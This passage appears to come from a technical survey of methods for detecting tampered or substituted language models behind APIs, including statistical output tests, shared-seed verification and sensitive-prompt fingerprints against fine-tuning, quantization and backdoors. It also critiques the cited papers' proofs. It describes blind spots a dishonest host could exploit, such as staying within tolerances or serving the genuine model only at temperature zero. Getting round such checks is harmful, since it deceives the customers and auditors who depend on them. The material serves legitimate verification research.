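For change A, the first step multiplies the number of answers needed by 70, because the full change is too large for the approximation, and the next step multiplies it by almost 100. Anthropic's misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of requests. If its effect had been the size of change A, detecting it would have taken about 1.4 million answers.

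The broken tie loses even more sensitivity at the first step, from full to 10% replacement, by a factor of over 200. Under full replacement, the second token never appears, which is easy to notice within a few answers. With 10% replacement, it still appears 45% of the time, down from 50%. Border inputs are therefore much better at detecting a complete change than a partial one.

Change B needs only ten times as many answers at each step, because a single appearance of the new token is still conclusive. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use this in a test called IRIS. They ask a model for random numbers or strings and train a classifier to pick out responses, called tells, that the original would rarely produce. The number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/s if tells are almost absent from the original's responses, but again as 1/s² if the original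 produces them regularly, because the checker then has to detect a small rise in a noisy count. For pairs of models with sufficiently different rates of tells, IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

Fang and colleagues tested partial replacement by sending each of their questions about obscure facts twice. They detected it 95% of the time when 15% to 34% of requests went to a cheap substitute, depending on the pair of models. When the substitute was similar in quality to the original, reaching the same detection rate required replacing 22% to 55% of requests.

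Logprobs could make partial changes much easier to detect, because each response contains probabilities from the model that produced it. If the changed model's logprobs lie clearly outside the original's usual fluctuations, one response from it is enough. When the changed model answers 10% of requests, 29 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one such response. The standard logprob score averages the responses, which shrinks the gap to a tenth and loses most of this advantage. A score based on individual outlying responses would suit this case better.

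## Telling tampering from ordinary variation

An unchanged model can fail any of these tests because its host may run it at a different temperature, on different hardware or with different software, and each of these can change the output distribution. The checker therefore has to rule out ordinary causes before calling a nonzero divergence tampering. The effects of some causes follow a formula the checker can fit, others can only be measured on honest servers, and for one cause there is no useful limit on the size of the effect.

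| Source of variation | Effect on the output distribution | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None, only the counts vary | Calculate its size, or remove most of it with a shared random seed |
| Temperature | Sharpens or flattens it, keeping the tokens in order | Fit one unknown number |
| Top-p and top-k | Cut off unlikely tokens and rescale the rest | Make the same cut, if the setting is known |
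| Batch size and hardware | Shift logits slightly, which can swap nearly tied tokens | Measure the shifts on honest servers |
| Serving software | Shifts logits, sometimes by more | Measure the shifts for each known program |
| Hidden system prompt | Can change any probability | Nothing, without knowing the text |

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the three-token example, with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token and raises the others to 73.1% and 26.9%. The total variation distance (TV) from the original distribution is 0.09, nearly as large as change A's, so a different sampling setting can easily shift the output distribution more than a light fine-tuning run does. Temperature and top-p matter less to a checker with logprobs, provided the host computes the logprobs at temperature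 1 and before removing any tokens.

### Numerical differences between honest servers

Rounding errors vary with the number of requests a server processes together. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes token probabilities. They ran four open models 50 times on the same questions, alongside 1 to 15 other requests, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

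The large variations occurred where a token's probability was between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax shrinks the effect near 0 and 1. With two possible tokens, a small shift δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A shift of 0.125 changes a probability of 50% by about 3.1 percentage points and a probability of 99% by about 0.12. The same factor determines how much a change in the weights affects the output probabilities, so prompts that split the probability between tokens are more sensitive to both weight changes and numerical noise. More queries reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove a lasting numerical difference between two servers.

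Fu and colleagues found similar variation on three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei, and in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion weights. This suggests a checker could estimate one model's noise from another's. However, every experiment used a single chip, and splitting a large model across several may add variation.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two tokens swapping ranks between runs. In one run the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", and in another it assigned 46.64% and 46.65%, so at temperature zero the two runs continue with different words. The gap between the logits changed by about 0.125, which is one bfloat16 rounding step for logits between 16 and 32. The TV between the runs is about 0.03, three times that of change B. If two honest servers always differed this much, a checker could tell them apart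 with about 2,800 answers at temperature 1, and with very few at temperature zero.

These differences accumulate over long answers. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 235-billion-weight model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the server's code so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. A host that accepted this slowdown would remove the noise from varying load, but a different chip or software version could still give different results.

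### Different software and hidden prompts

Cai and colleagues compared greedy (temperature-zero) answers from several commercial services with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across 100 prompts, the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. They also report that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two deployments of the same model can be quite large, even when one is at a reputable host such as Together AI. They attribute this to differences in serving software and conclude that an MMD alarm cannot be fully trusted. That explanation assumes the host ran unmodified weights, which outsiders could not check.

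Firmer evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which changing the software that served a model was easier to detect than a small change in temperature. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, hosted models themselves and monitored them with a fixed set of prompts, using 800 requests per check. When they switched a model's serving software from vLLM to Transformers, the next check raised an alarm. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

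Their monitor also raised an alarm in December 2025 about a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a change in the outputs, but the cause was not tampering. Hosts also differ in how often their outputs change. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi-K2 at the host DeepInfra found a change, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, found none. A checker needs to know how often an endpoint changes before drawing strong conclusions from one alarm.

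Hidden system prompts are harder to allow for, because an instruction can change the probability of any token. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to settings set off the test for some models but not for others. The checker can supply a system prompt but cannot confirm that the host adds nothing to it. It helps to decide in advance what the host has promised. If the official service includes a search tool or a standard instruction, the reference answers should come from that service, so that these features count as normal behaviour. An alarm caused by an undisclosed instruction is then justified even if the weights are intact, because the instruction departs from the promised service.

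### Temperature and the two rules of RESF

Temperature is easier to handle, because it can change a distribution in only one way. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, use this in a test for hosts that may not disclose their temperature. The owner records the probabilities pᵢ of a prompt's likely next tokens at a fairly high temperature, T₀. Each pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T₀), where zᵢ is the token's logit. Raising it to the power b gives exp(bzᵢ/T₀), which is what the model would produce at temperature T₀/b. Every temperature therefore produces a member of one family:

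$$q_i(b)=\frac{p_i^{\,b}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,b}},\qquad b=\frac{T_0}{T}$$

A b of 1 reproduces the recorded distribution, and larger values correspond to lower temperatures. RESF fits only values of at least 1, which assumes that the host's temperature is no higher than the recording's. The researchers chose prompts for which the original model's answers were predictable but would change sharply if its weights changed. They recorded every token with a probability above 1% at temperature 0.7 and then applied two rules to the suspect model's answers.

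Rule E covers tokens outside the recorded set. If the original produces such tokens with total probability p_out, the chance that at least one appears in n answers is 1 − (1 − p_out)ⁿ. For a false-alarm budget of α, the rule raises an alarm if the first one appears within

$$N_E=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-p_{\text{out}})}\right\rceil$$

answers. With p_out at 0.1% and a budget of 1%, N_E is 11. Rounding up puts the actual false-alarm rate slightly over budget, at 1.09%. Lowering the temperature normally makes the unrecorded tokens rarer, so the rule becomes safer, but raising it makes them more common. If the original splits its probability 99.9% to 0.1% between one recorded and one unrecorded token at temperature 0.7, the unrecorded token rises to 0.8% at temperature 1, and the chance of a false alarm rises to 8%.

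Rule P covers the proportions among the tokens. From the 30th answer to the 100th, the checker repeats three steps after every answer:

1. Find the b that makes the observed counts most likely.
2. Use that b to compute the expected count eᵢ for each token, and compare it with the observed count nᵢ through Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(n_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

3. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

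Each of 71 checks can cross the threshold by chance, so each is allowed only 1/71 of the total false-alarm probability. With three recorded tokens and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, this raises the threshold from 6.0 to 14.5.

Suppose the owner recorded the three-token example at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. One host halves the temperature, which changes the probabilities to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Another tampers with the model so that they become 80%, 5% and 15%. Typical counts from 100 answers would give these results:

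| | Observed counts | Expected counts after fitting b | Fitted b | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | 87, 12, 1 | 87.4, 11.2, 1.4 | 2.06 | 0.2 |
| Tampering | 80, 5, 15 | 71.6, 21.8, 6.6 | 1.19 | 24.5 |

Rule P accepts the first host and flags the second, because no temperature can make the third token more likely than the second. If b were not fitted, the first host would have a chi-squared of about 20 and would also fail.

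Some tampering also produces a distribution inside the family. If fine-tuning changed the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), the effect on this prompt would be the same as halving the temperature, so Rule P could not detect it. Comparing prompts could help, because a host that uses one temperature should produce roughly the same b on all of them. RESF fits b separately for each prompt and doesn't make this comparison. Two exactly tied tokens remain tied at every temperature, so any lasting imbalance between them must have another cause.

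Hu and colleagues ran the unchanged model at ten temperatures, with the reference recorded at 0.7, and measured how often the two rules together raised a false alarm:

| Temperature | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.17% |
| 0.3 | 0.52% |
| 0.4 | 0.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 0.6 | 1.37% |
| 0.7 | 1.53% |
| 0.8 | 1.76% |
| 0.9 | 1.61% |
| 1.0 | 2.12% |

The false-alarm rate rises with temperature, mostly as expected, and stays well within the nominal budget. It is still high for continuous monitoring, since at 1.53% an hourly check would produce a false alarm about every three days. The researchers also varied top-p and top-k, but they report only detection rates for those settings, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. A top-p cut removes tokens completely, which puts it outside the temperature family, so with enough answers Rule P would flag it as tampering.

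### Sharing the random seed

If the checker knows the random numbers behind each answer, most of the sampling noise disappears. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampling method common to many servers. The server draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with its softmax probability. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker with the same seed and a trusted copy of the model can repeat the selection.

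Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.5. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 2.3, 1.9 and −0.5, so an honest server returns the first token. If the suspect server returns the second token, DiFR assigns a score of 0.4, the difference between the two tokens' totals. A matching token scores zero. The checker caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those of honest servers.

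Sharing a random seed with a trusted copy can reduce the number of answers needed to detect a change. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, detecting a 0.1 decrease in the first logit took about 4,900 answers. With a shared seed, the changed model returns a different token from the trusted copy in 2.3% of answers. If honest servers always matched the trusted copy, a single mismatch would prove the change, and 131 answers would have a 95% chance of including one.

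Even honest servers do not always match. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of their tokens did, and numerical noise explains the rest. The researchers' score separates tampering from noise better than a count of mismatches does, because noise usually flips only choices that were already very close. They tested three models and collected about a million tokens in each configuration. For 4-bit quantization, the AUC over false-alarm rates up to 1% exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Compressing the model's cache (the stored intermediate results it reuses for each new token) to 8 bits was a subtler change and took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

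A simpler test averages how improbable the suspect's tokens are under the original model. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model so that this average matched the original's, the simpler test did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the substitution because it uses the shared seed to compare individual tokens, and changing the temperature does not make those match.

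Variation among honest servers now limits what a checker can detect. The researchers represented this variation by pooling results from different chips and ways of splitting the model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a checker that simply averaged the scores could not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 against the pooled variation. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. One honest serving program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit cache did. The researchers left it out of the main pool because including it would have meant accepting that much tampering too.

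DiFR requires the model's weights, the host's sampling code and control over the seed, so customers cannot use it on proprietary models. At temperature zero it works without a seed, since the server should always choose the token with the highest logit. A dishonest host could pass this temperature-zero check by running the genuine model only for temperature-zero requests.

### "Exactly equal" or "close enough"

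Most of the tests described so far take as their null hypothesis that the output distributions are exactly equal. This makes the false-alarm rate easy to control in theory, but the guarantee holds only if honest servers have equal distributions. When hardware or software makes them differ slightly, collecting more answers makes an alarm more likely, and a large enough test will flag every such server. Chauvin and colleagues define the null hypothesis for B3IT as unchanged weights, but the test measures only outputs. They note that chip selection, compiler settings and misrouted requests can also alter outputs, so an alarm alone does not show that the weights have changed.

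The alternative is to choose a tolerance ε and test whether the two distributions are further apart than that. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test around betting:

1. Send a prompt to both models and score each answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1.
2. Use a small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, to convert each score into a number between −q and q, where q is below 1/2. Its training pushes the original's numbers above the suspect's.
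3. Start with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt multiply it by

$$\frac{1+\varphi(\text{original's score})-\varphi(\text{suspect's score})}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The distance between the models is the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. If it is at most ε, the expected value of the multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The wealth then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This holds however many times the checker looks, so the test can continue indefinitely and, unlike Rule P, does not need to divide its false-alarm budget. If the multiplier typically raised the wealth by 1%, an alarm would come after about 300 prompts.

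Richter and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, by measuring changes they considered acceptable. Running Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038. With ε at that value, the test flagged all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every one of 24 repetitions with 4,000 samples each. Detection rates fell as they raised ε towards each version's actual distance. For translation quality, they set ε at 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt, and the test usually detected a replacement model within 100 samples.

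Any tampering that moves the scores by less than the tolerance ε is part of the null hypothesis, so more samples will not reliably reveal it. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to refuse less often was at a distance of 0.076 from the original. The distance is proportional to the share of requests sent to the changed model, so a host could send it 5% of requests and stay within a tolerance of 0.0038. The same tolerance covers any change that affects fewer than 0.38% of answers, however harmful those answers are. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. It also misses changes that do not affect the chosen score, so a toxicity test could pass a model that has become worse at arithmetic.

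A tolerance based on numerical noise has the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues suggest running a trusted server with a small deliberate change, such as an 8-bit cache or a temperature of 1.1, and treating any score up to that server's score as harmless. The checker then doesn't need to test every honest configuration, but will also accept any tampering that scores as low. To keep the tolerance small, the checker first has to reduce ordinary variation by fixing the temperature, matching the host's hardware and software, and sharing the seed where possible.

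## Fingerprints built from the original model alone

Testers can detect smaller changes by reducing ordinary variation or by sending prompts whose outputs are more sensitive to tampering. B3IT finds such prompts by trial and error. An owner who has the original weights can instead search for them directly, by computing how much each candidate prompt's output would change if the weights changed. These methods use no examples of tampered models, but they must assume something about the direction in which tampering pushes the weights, and how well they detect unexpected changes depends on that assumption.

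### Sensitive samples

The approach began with image classifiers. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, looked for images whose outputs would change as much as possible when the weights changed by some unknown small amount Δ. If g is the gradient of one output with respect to the weights, the output moves by about gᵀΔ, and

$$(g^{\top}\Delta)^2=\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\cos^2\varphi$$

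where φ is the angle between g and Δ. Since they didn't know Δ, they dropped the angle and searched for images with the largest squared gradient, summed over all outputs.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its output are (3, 0) for one image and (0, 1) for another. The method selects the first image because its gradient has the larger norm. But if tampering raises only the second weight, by 0.1, the output for the first image stays the same while the output for the second rises by 0.1. The first image is the better choice only on average over all directions of weight change, where its squared response is nine times as large. A large gradient norm therefore identifies the best input if tampering is equally likely to change the weights in any direction.

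He and colleagues started from ordinary photographs and adjusted the pixels slightly to increase the gradient. They counted only the weights in the last layer, which every attack they knew of modified. They then chose a set of images that together activated as many neurons as possible, because small changes to weights leading out of an inactive neuron do not affect the output. Ten images activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons they tracked in a face-recognition network.

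One such image detected a backdoor in that network 94.1% of the time, and two detected it 99.8% of the time. Rounding another network's weights to 8 bits was harder to detect. One image detected it 50.3% of the time, and ten detected it 99.96% of the time. Ordinary photographs did much worse. When the researchers retrained a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs, two ordinary images revealed the change only 10.6% of the time. There were no false alarms, because an unchanged classifier always gives the same image the same label.

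The conference version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* by He, Zhang and Lee, lists the ability to detect unknown attacks as a requirement for a good fingerprint. The closest test of this in the 2018 version added random noise to a share of the weights in a one-layer network. With 1% of the weights altered, the detection rate was above 95%. But random noise has no preferred direction, which matches the method's assumption, so this test doesn't show what happens when that assumption is false.

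### Inputs near a decision boundary

A large gradient does not guarantee that tampering will change the label. If the leading class is ahead by a margin m, tampering must reduce that lead by more than m to flip the label. Later methods therefore used inputs close to a decision boundary, where two or more classes are nearly tied.

In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) found such images without using gradients. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and added noise to the code until the classifier's label changed. They then generated many images with about that much noise, which placed them on both sides of the boundary, and kept the ones that looked natural. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a single image detected a pruned model about 57% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and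 so more boundaries, a single image did so over 90% of the time. With five images, the detection rate was 100% in every experiment on both datasets.

*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents IBSF, a method that moves images to points where K classes meet. It adjusts each image to maximise the entropy of the K classes' probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. With one image, IBSF detected an attack aimed at individual pictures on CIFAR-10 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% of the time with K = 10.

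Bai and colleagues' proof does not establish this trend. They define sensitivity as the average of −Σ y′ᵢ ln yᵢ, where yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the probabilities of class i before and after tampering. They assume that tampering is as likely to raise a probability as to lower it, so y′ᵢ averages to yᵢ, and the formula reduces to the entropy of the original prediction. But the formula also equals that entropy when nothing has changed, so it does not measure a reaction to tampering.

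The trend has a simpler explanation. If K classes are exactly tied and tampering shifts their scores at random, the model keeps its original label with probability 1/K. The label therefore changes half the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten. The measured rates are lower, probably in part because the classes are only nearly tied on these images.

How well a method detects tampering can depend on where it assumes the tampering occurred. With K = 2 and a single image, sensitive samples detected a Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 more often than IBSF did, by 3.7 percentage points. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the attack's heavy changes to the last layer, the only layer that sensitive samples take into account.

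*SDBF* combines the two ideas. A weight change must have a length of at least about m/‖g‖ to flip a label, where g is now the gradient of the gap between the two classes. The best inputs therefore have a small margin and a large gradient, and SDBF searches for images near steep decision boundaries.

### How ESF builds a fingerprint

Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting (ESF), from several of the researchers behind IBSF, allows for a language model's random sampling by recording a set of acceptable tokens instead of one expected label:

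1. Start from a randomly chosen text and adjust it to increase the output's sensitivity to the weights. Repeat this for 2,500 texts and keep the 500 most sensitive prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the 50 tokens that the original model considers most likely to come first in its answer.
3. To assemble a test, pick one prompt at random. Then keep adding the prompt that is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, measured by the model's internal representations.
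4. Send the chosen prompts to the suspect model, and raise an alarm if any answer begins with a token outside the recorded set for its prompt.

Sensitivity in step 1 means the norm of the gradient of all the logits with respect to all the weights. Maximising it directly is expensive, because the quantity to be maximised is itself a gradient and the search needs second derivatives. ESF replaces it with something the model computes anyway. The last layer turns a hidden vector a into logits by zᵢ = wᵢᵀa + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the list of weights belonging to token i. The gradient of zᵢ with respect to wᵢ is simply a, so over a vocabulary of V tokens,

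$$S_{\text{last}}=\sqrt{V}\,\lVert a\rVert$$

With four tokens and a hidden vector of (3, 4), which has length 5, the sensitivity is 10. A longer hidden vector makes the logits more sensitive to the last layer's weights.

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the shortcut reduced the time per prompt for Qwen2.5-7B from 509 to 147 seconds. But when a single prompt was used to detect a backdoor trained into the last three layers, the detection rate was 2 to 15 percentage points lower with the shortcut than with the full gradient, depending on the model. With five prompts, the difference almost disappeared.

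### Where ESF's theory falls short

Bai and colleagues argue that raising the last layer's sensitivity also raises that of every other layer. They prove that the ratio between two layers' sensitivities lies within fixed limits, but the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer can stretch a signal by a factor between 0.5 and 2, twenty layers allow the ratio to range from about one millionth to one million. The last layer's sensitivity could therefore double while the whole network's fell, so the proof does not support the claim that any increase in one layer's sensitivity increases the total. The better evidence is an experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, in which the sensitivities rose together.

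Another weakness is the step from logits to probabilities. A longer hidden vector also tends to spread the logits further apart, which makes the output distribution sharper and harder to move. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 2, so the more likely token has a probability of 88%. Doubling the hidden vector doubles the difference to 4 and raises that probability to 98%. A small change to the last layer's weights now moves the difference twice as far, but the probability responds only a sixth as strongly to each unit of movement, so it shifts about a third as much as before. ESF's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the softmax always passes on at least a fixed share of any logit change. There is no such minimum, because the share approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 100%.

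The test in step 4 partly compensates for this. It requires a token from outside the original's top 50, so it detects tampering that overturns the prediction and doesn't depend on small shifts among likely tokens. But it can't detect tampering that only reorders the 50 recorded tokens, however drastically.

### RESF's objective

Regularized-Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting (RESF) has the same purpose but starts from the KL divergence. For a small weight change Δ, the KL between the old and new output distributions is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the prompt's Fisher information matrix. Hu and colleagues choose prompts in three steps:

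1. Δ is unknown, so they replace ΔᵀFΔ with the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is proportional to the average of ΔᵀFΔ over all directions of a change of fixed length.
2. The trace is expensive to compute, so they look for something smaller that is easier to maximise. They choose the gradient of the entropy, H = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), and show that a large gradient forces the trace to be large.
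3. They subtract a multiple of the entropy itself, so that the original model's answers to the chosen prompts are predictable.

The search then maximises

$$J=\lVert\nabla_W H\rVert-\lambda H$$

where λ sets how much predictability counts. It first treats the prompt as a list of adjustable vectors, and then replaces the vectors with real tokens that preserve the effect. Building 100 prompts for a 7-billion-weight model took about eight hours on two Nvidia H20 chips.

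The bound in step 2 is correct, but the published proof is not. Hu and colleagues assume that |1 + ln P(x)| never exceeds ln V for any token, where V is the vocabulary size. With Llama 3's vocabulary, ln V is 11.8, and a token with a probability of one in a billion already gives 19.7. Subtracting the average of ln P(x) before applying the same inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) repairs the argument and gives a sharper result:

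$$\operatorname{tr}F\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_W H\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ln P)}$$

The variance never exceeds (ln V)², so the original bound follows.

A lower bound can be true and still be a poor guide, and this one fails completely at a tie. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the gap between their logits responds equally strongly to the weights on every prompt. The table compares the trace of F with the entropy gradient that RESF uses in its place, at temperature 1:

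| Leading token's probability | Trace of F | Entropy gradient | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 82% | 0.148 | 0.224 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

The trace is highest at the tie, but entropy also peaks there, so its gradient is zero. RESF therefore gives the lowest possible score to the prompts that B3IT looks for. Before the entropy penalty is applied, the RESF score is highest when the leading token has a probability of about 82%, and the penalty moves that peak towards 100%.

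### Two guarantees that do not hold as stated

Hu and colleagues also claim limits on false alarms and misses. They first claim that the original model produces a token other than its most likely one with a probability of at most H/ln V. This is false when two tokens each have a probability of 50%. The model then produces the second token half the time, but the formula gives a limit of only 5.9% with Llama 3's vocabulary.

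The mistake is in the choice of the worst case. The proof spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which produces the most entropy for a given chance of an unexpected token. For a given entropy, this is the best case. A correct bound is

$$1-p_{\max}\le\frac{H}{2\ln 2}$$

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token. Two equally likely tokens reach this limit exactly. To guarantee that unexpected tokens appear less than 1% of the time, the entropy has to be below 0.014 nats. The published formula would accept 0.118 nats, at which a two-token prompt produces its second token about 2.5% of the time.

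This error has little practical effect on RESF, because its two-rule test compares many answers with a recorded distribution and controls false alarms separately. The bound would matter for a checker who raised an alarm at the first unexpected token.

The second result wrongly states that any tampering of length η lowers the top token's probability by at least η‖G‖, apart from a small correction, where G is the gradient of that probability. A weight change Δ of length η changes the probability by about GᵀΔ, which can be anything from −η‖G‖ to +η‖G‖. The largest drop occurs only if the weights move exactly against the gradient. The probability stays about the same if they move at right angles to the gradient, and rises if they move with it.

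For random changes to a model with half a billion weights, |GᵀΔ| is typically about 22,000 times smaller than η‖G‖, and half of the changes raise the probability. ESF's proof makes a similar mistake when it multiplies the sensitivity by the length of the change and ignores the direction. ESF's claim about the logits holds only on average over random directions, and only up to a constant factor.

### Real tampering has a direction

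All of these methods therefore assume, as He and colleagues did in 2018, that tampering is equally likely in all directions. The assumption is explicit in IBSF and ESF, where it is called "isotropic" tampering. RESF makes it by using the trace.

LoRA clearly violates this assumption. A typical 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a LoRA correction built from two matrices of width 8 has only 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many. The trace adds up a prompt's sensitivity to weight changes in every direction, including the large majority that LoRA cannot make. A prompt with a huge trace may therefore react far less to LoRA than one with a much smaller trace.

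This doesn't always make the checker's task harder. Fine-tuning changes the weights in order to change the outputs, so its direction may well affect outputs more than a random direction of the same length would. A backdoor, however, is meant to leave outputs on ordinary prompts unchanged. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger for a given fingerprint, so the evidence for these methods has to come from experiments.

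### Detection rates

ESF and RESF used the same five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned them for one pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For the backdoors, 10% of the examples contained a trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the models.

| Tampering | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
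|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | 99.99–100% |
| Last three layers | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | 99.99% |
| LoRA | 56–80% | 99.8–100% | 32–64% | 97.8–99.99% |
| Backdoor, full | 76–100% | 100% | 76–89% | 99.99–100% |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 48–96% | 99.6–100% | 59–74% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 63–87% | 99.8–100% | 35–55% | 96.4–99.99% |
| 8-bit quantization | 43–66% | 99.2–100% | 38–82% | 97.0–99.99% |
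| 4-bit quantization | 56–81% | 99.6–100% | 62–86% | 99.99–100% |
| Replacement | 67–100% | 99.8–100% | 64–93% | 99.99–100% |

These rates are high for so few prompts. Model Equality Testing, for example, sends 250 requests and had difficulty detecting 8-bit copies of several models. But RESF sends each prompt up to 100 times, so five prompts can take 500 requests, while ESF's rule needs only one answer per prompt. Hu and colleagues do not compare RESF with ESF. On LoRA, ESF has higher single-prompt rates with far fewer requests, although the two studies may have trained their LoRA versions differently.

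On every model, LoRA is the hardest kind of fine-tuning for RESF to detect. This fits the concern about direction, but it could also be because LoRA tends to change the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. An experiment could separate the two explanations by scaling random changes and LoRA changes to the same length and comparing how often the same prompts detect them, but neither study does this.

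Even when Qwen2.5-0.5B had been trained on poisoned data for only ten steps, RESF detected the change 37.7% of the time with one prompt and 98.8% of the time with five.

### How five prompts can do so much better than one

RESF's detection rate rises more between one prompt and five than it would if the prompts worked independently. For LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the single-prompt rate is 37.9%. If the checker raised an alarm whenever at least one of five independent prompts did, the rate would be 1 − 0.621⁵, or 90.8%, but Hu and colleagues report 98.8%. For Mistral 7B, the single-prompt rate is 32.0%, which gives 85.5% by the same calculation, and the reported rate is 97.8%.

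The reported false alarm rates don't fit the any-prompt rule either. For Qwen2.5-0.5B they fall from 1.52% with one prompt to 0.54% with five, whereas the rule would raise them to about 7.4%. Requiring alarms from at least two of the five prompts would cut false alarms to 0.2%, but it would also cut detection to 62%. No rule that counts alarms from independent prompts comes close to both the reported detection rate and the reported false alarm rate. Making one decision from the combined evidence of all 500 answers could both raise detection and lower false alarms. The paper does not say how it combines prompts, so nobody can reproduce the five-prompt results from its description.

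The single-prompt figures may also be less precise than they look. Six of the eight detection rates for fine-tuned, poisoned and compressed versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B match multiples of 1/66 to two decimal places, and so does the false-alarm rate. This suggests that they come from 66 trials, although 100 prompts tested ten times each would give 1,000. With 66 trials, the 1.52% would be a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The 37.9% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

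ESF does state its rule, which is to raise an alarm if any prompt detects tampering. Its detection rates also exceed what independent prompts would achieve, but the choice of prompts may explain this. Against a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt had a detection rate of 47.6%, so two independent prompts would reach 72.5%. Two prompts chosen at random reached only 61.6%, because they tended to miss the same tampered models. Two chosen to be far apart reached 88.2%, apparently because each detected tampered models that the other missed.

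ESF's false-alarm figures are harder to explain. There were no false alarms when the host sampled from at most the 50 most likely tokens, as the method intends. When the host sampled from the top 100, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. But under the any-prompt rule, adding prompts cannot lower the rate, and five independent prompts would raise it to about 45%. Either the experiment used a different rule or one of the figures is wrong.

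### What the optimisation contributes

Hu and colleagues tested single prompts of several kinds on poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Prompts | Full fine-tuning | Last three layers | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 23.7% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Low entropy only | 42.9% | 35.2% | 16.1% |
| Entropy gradient only | 64.3% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| RESF (both) | 89.4% | 62.1% | 42.3% |
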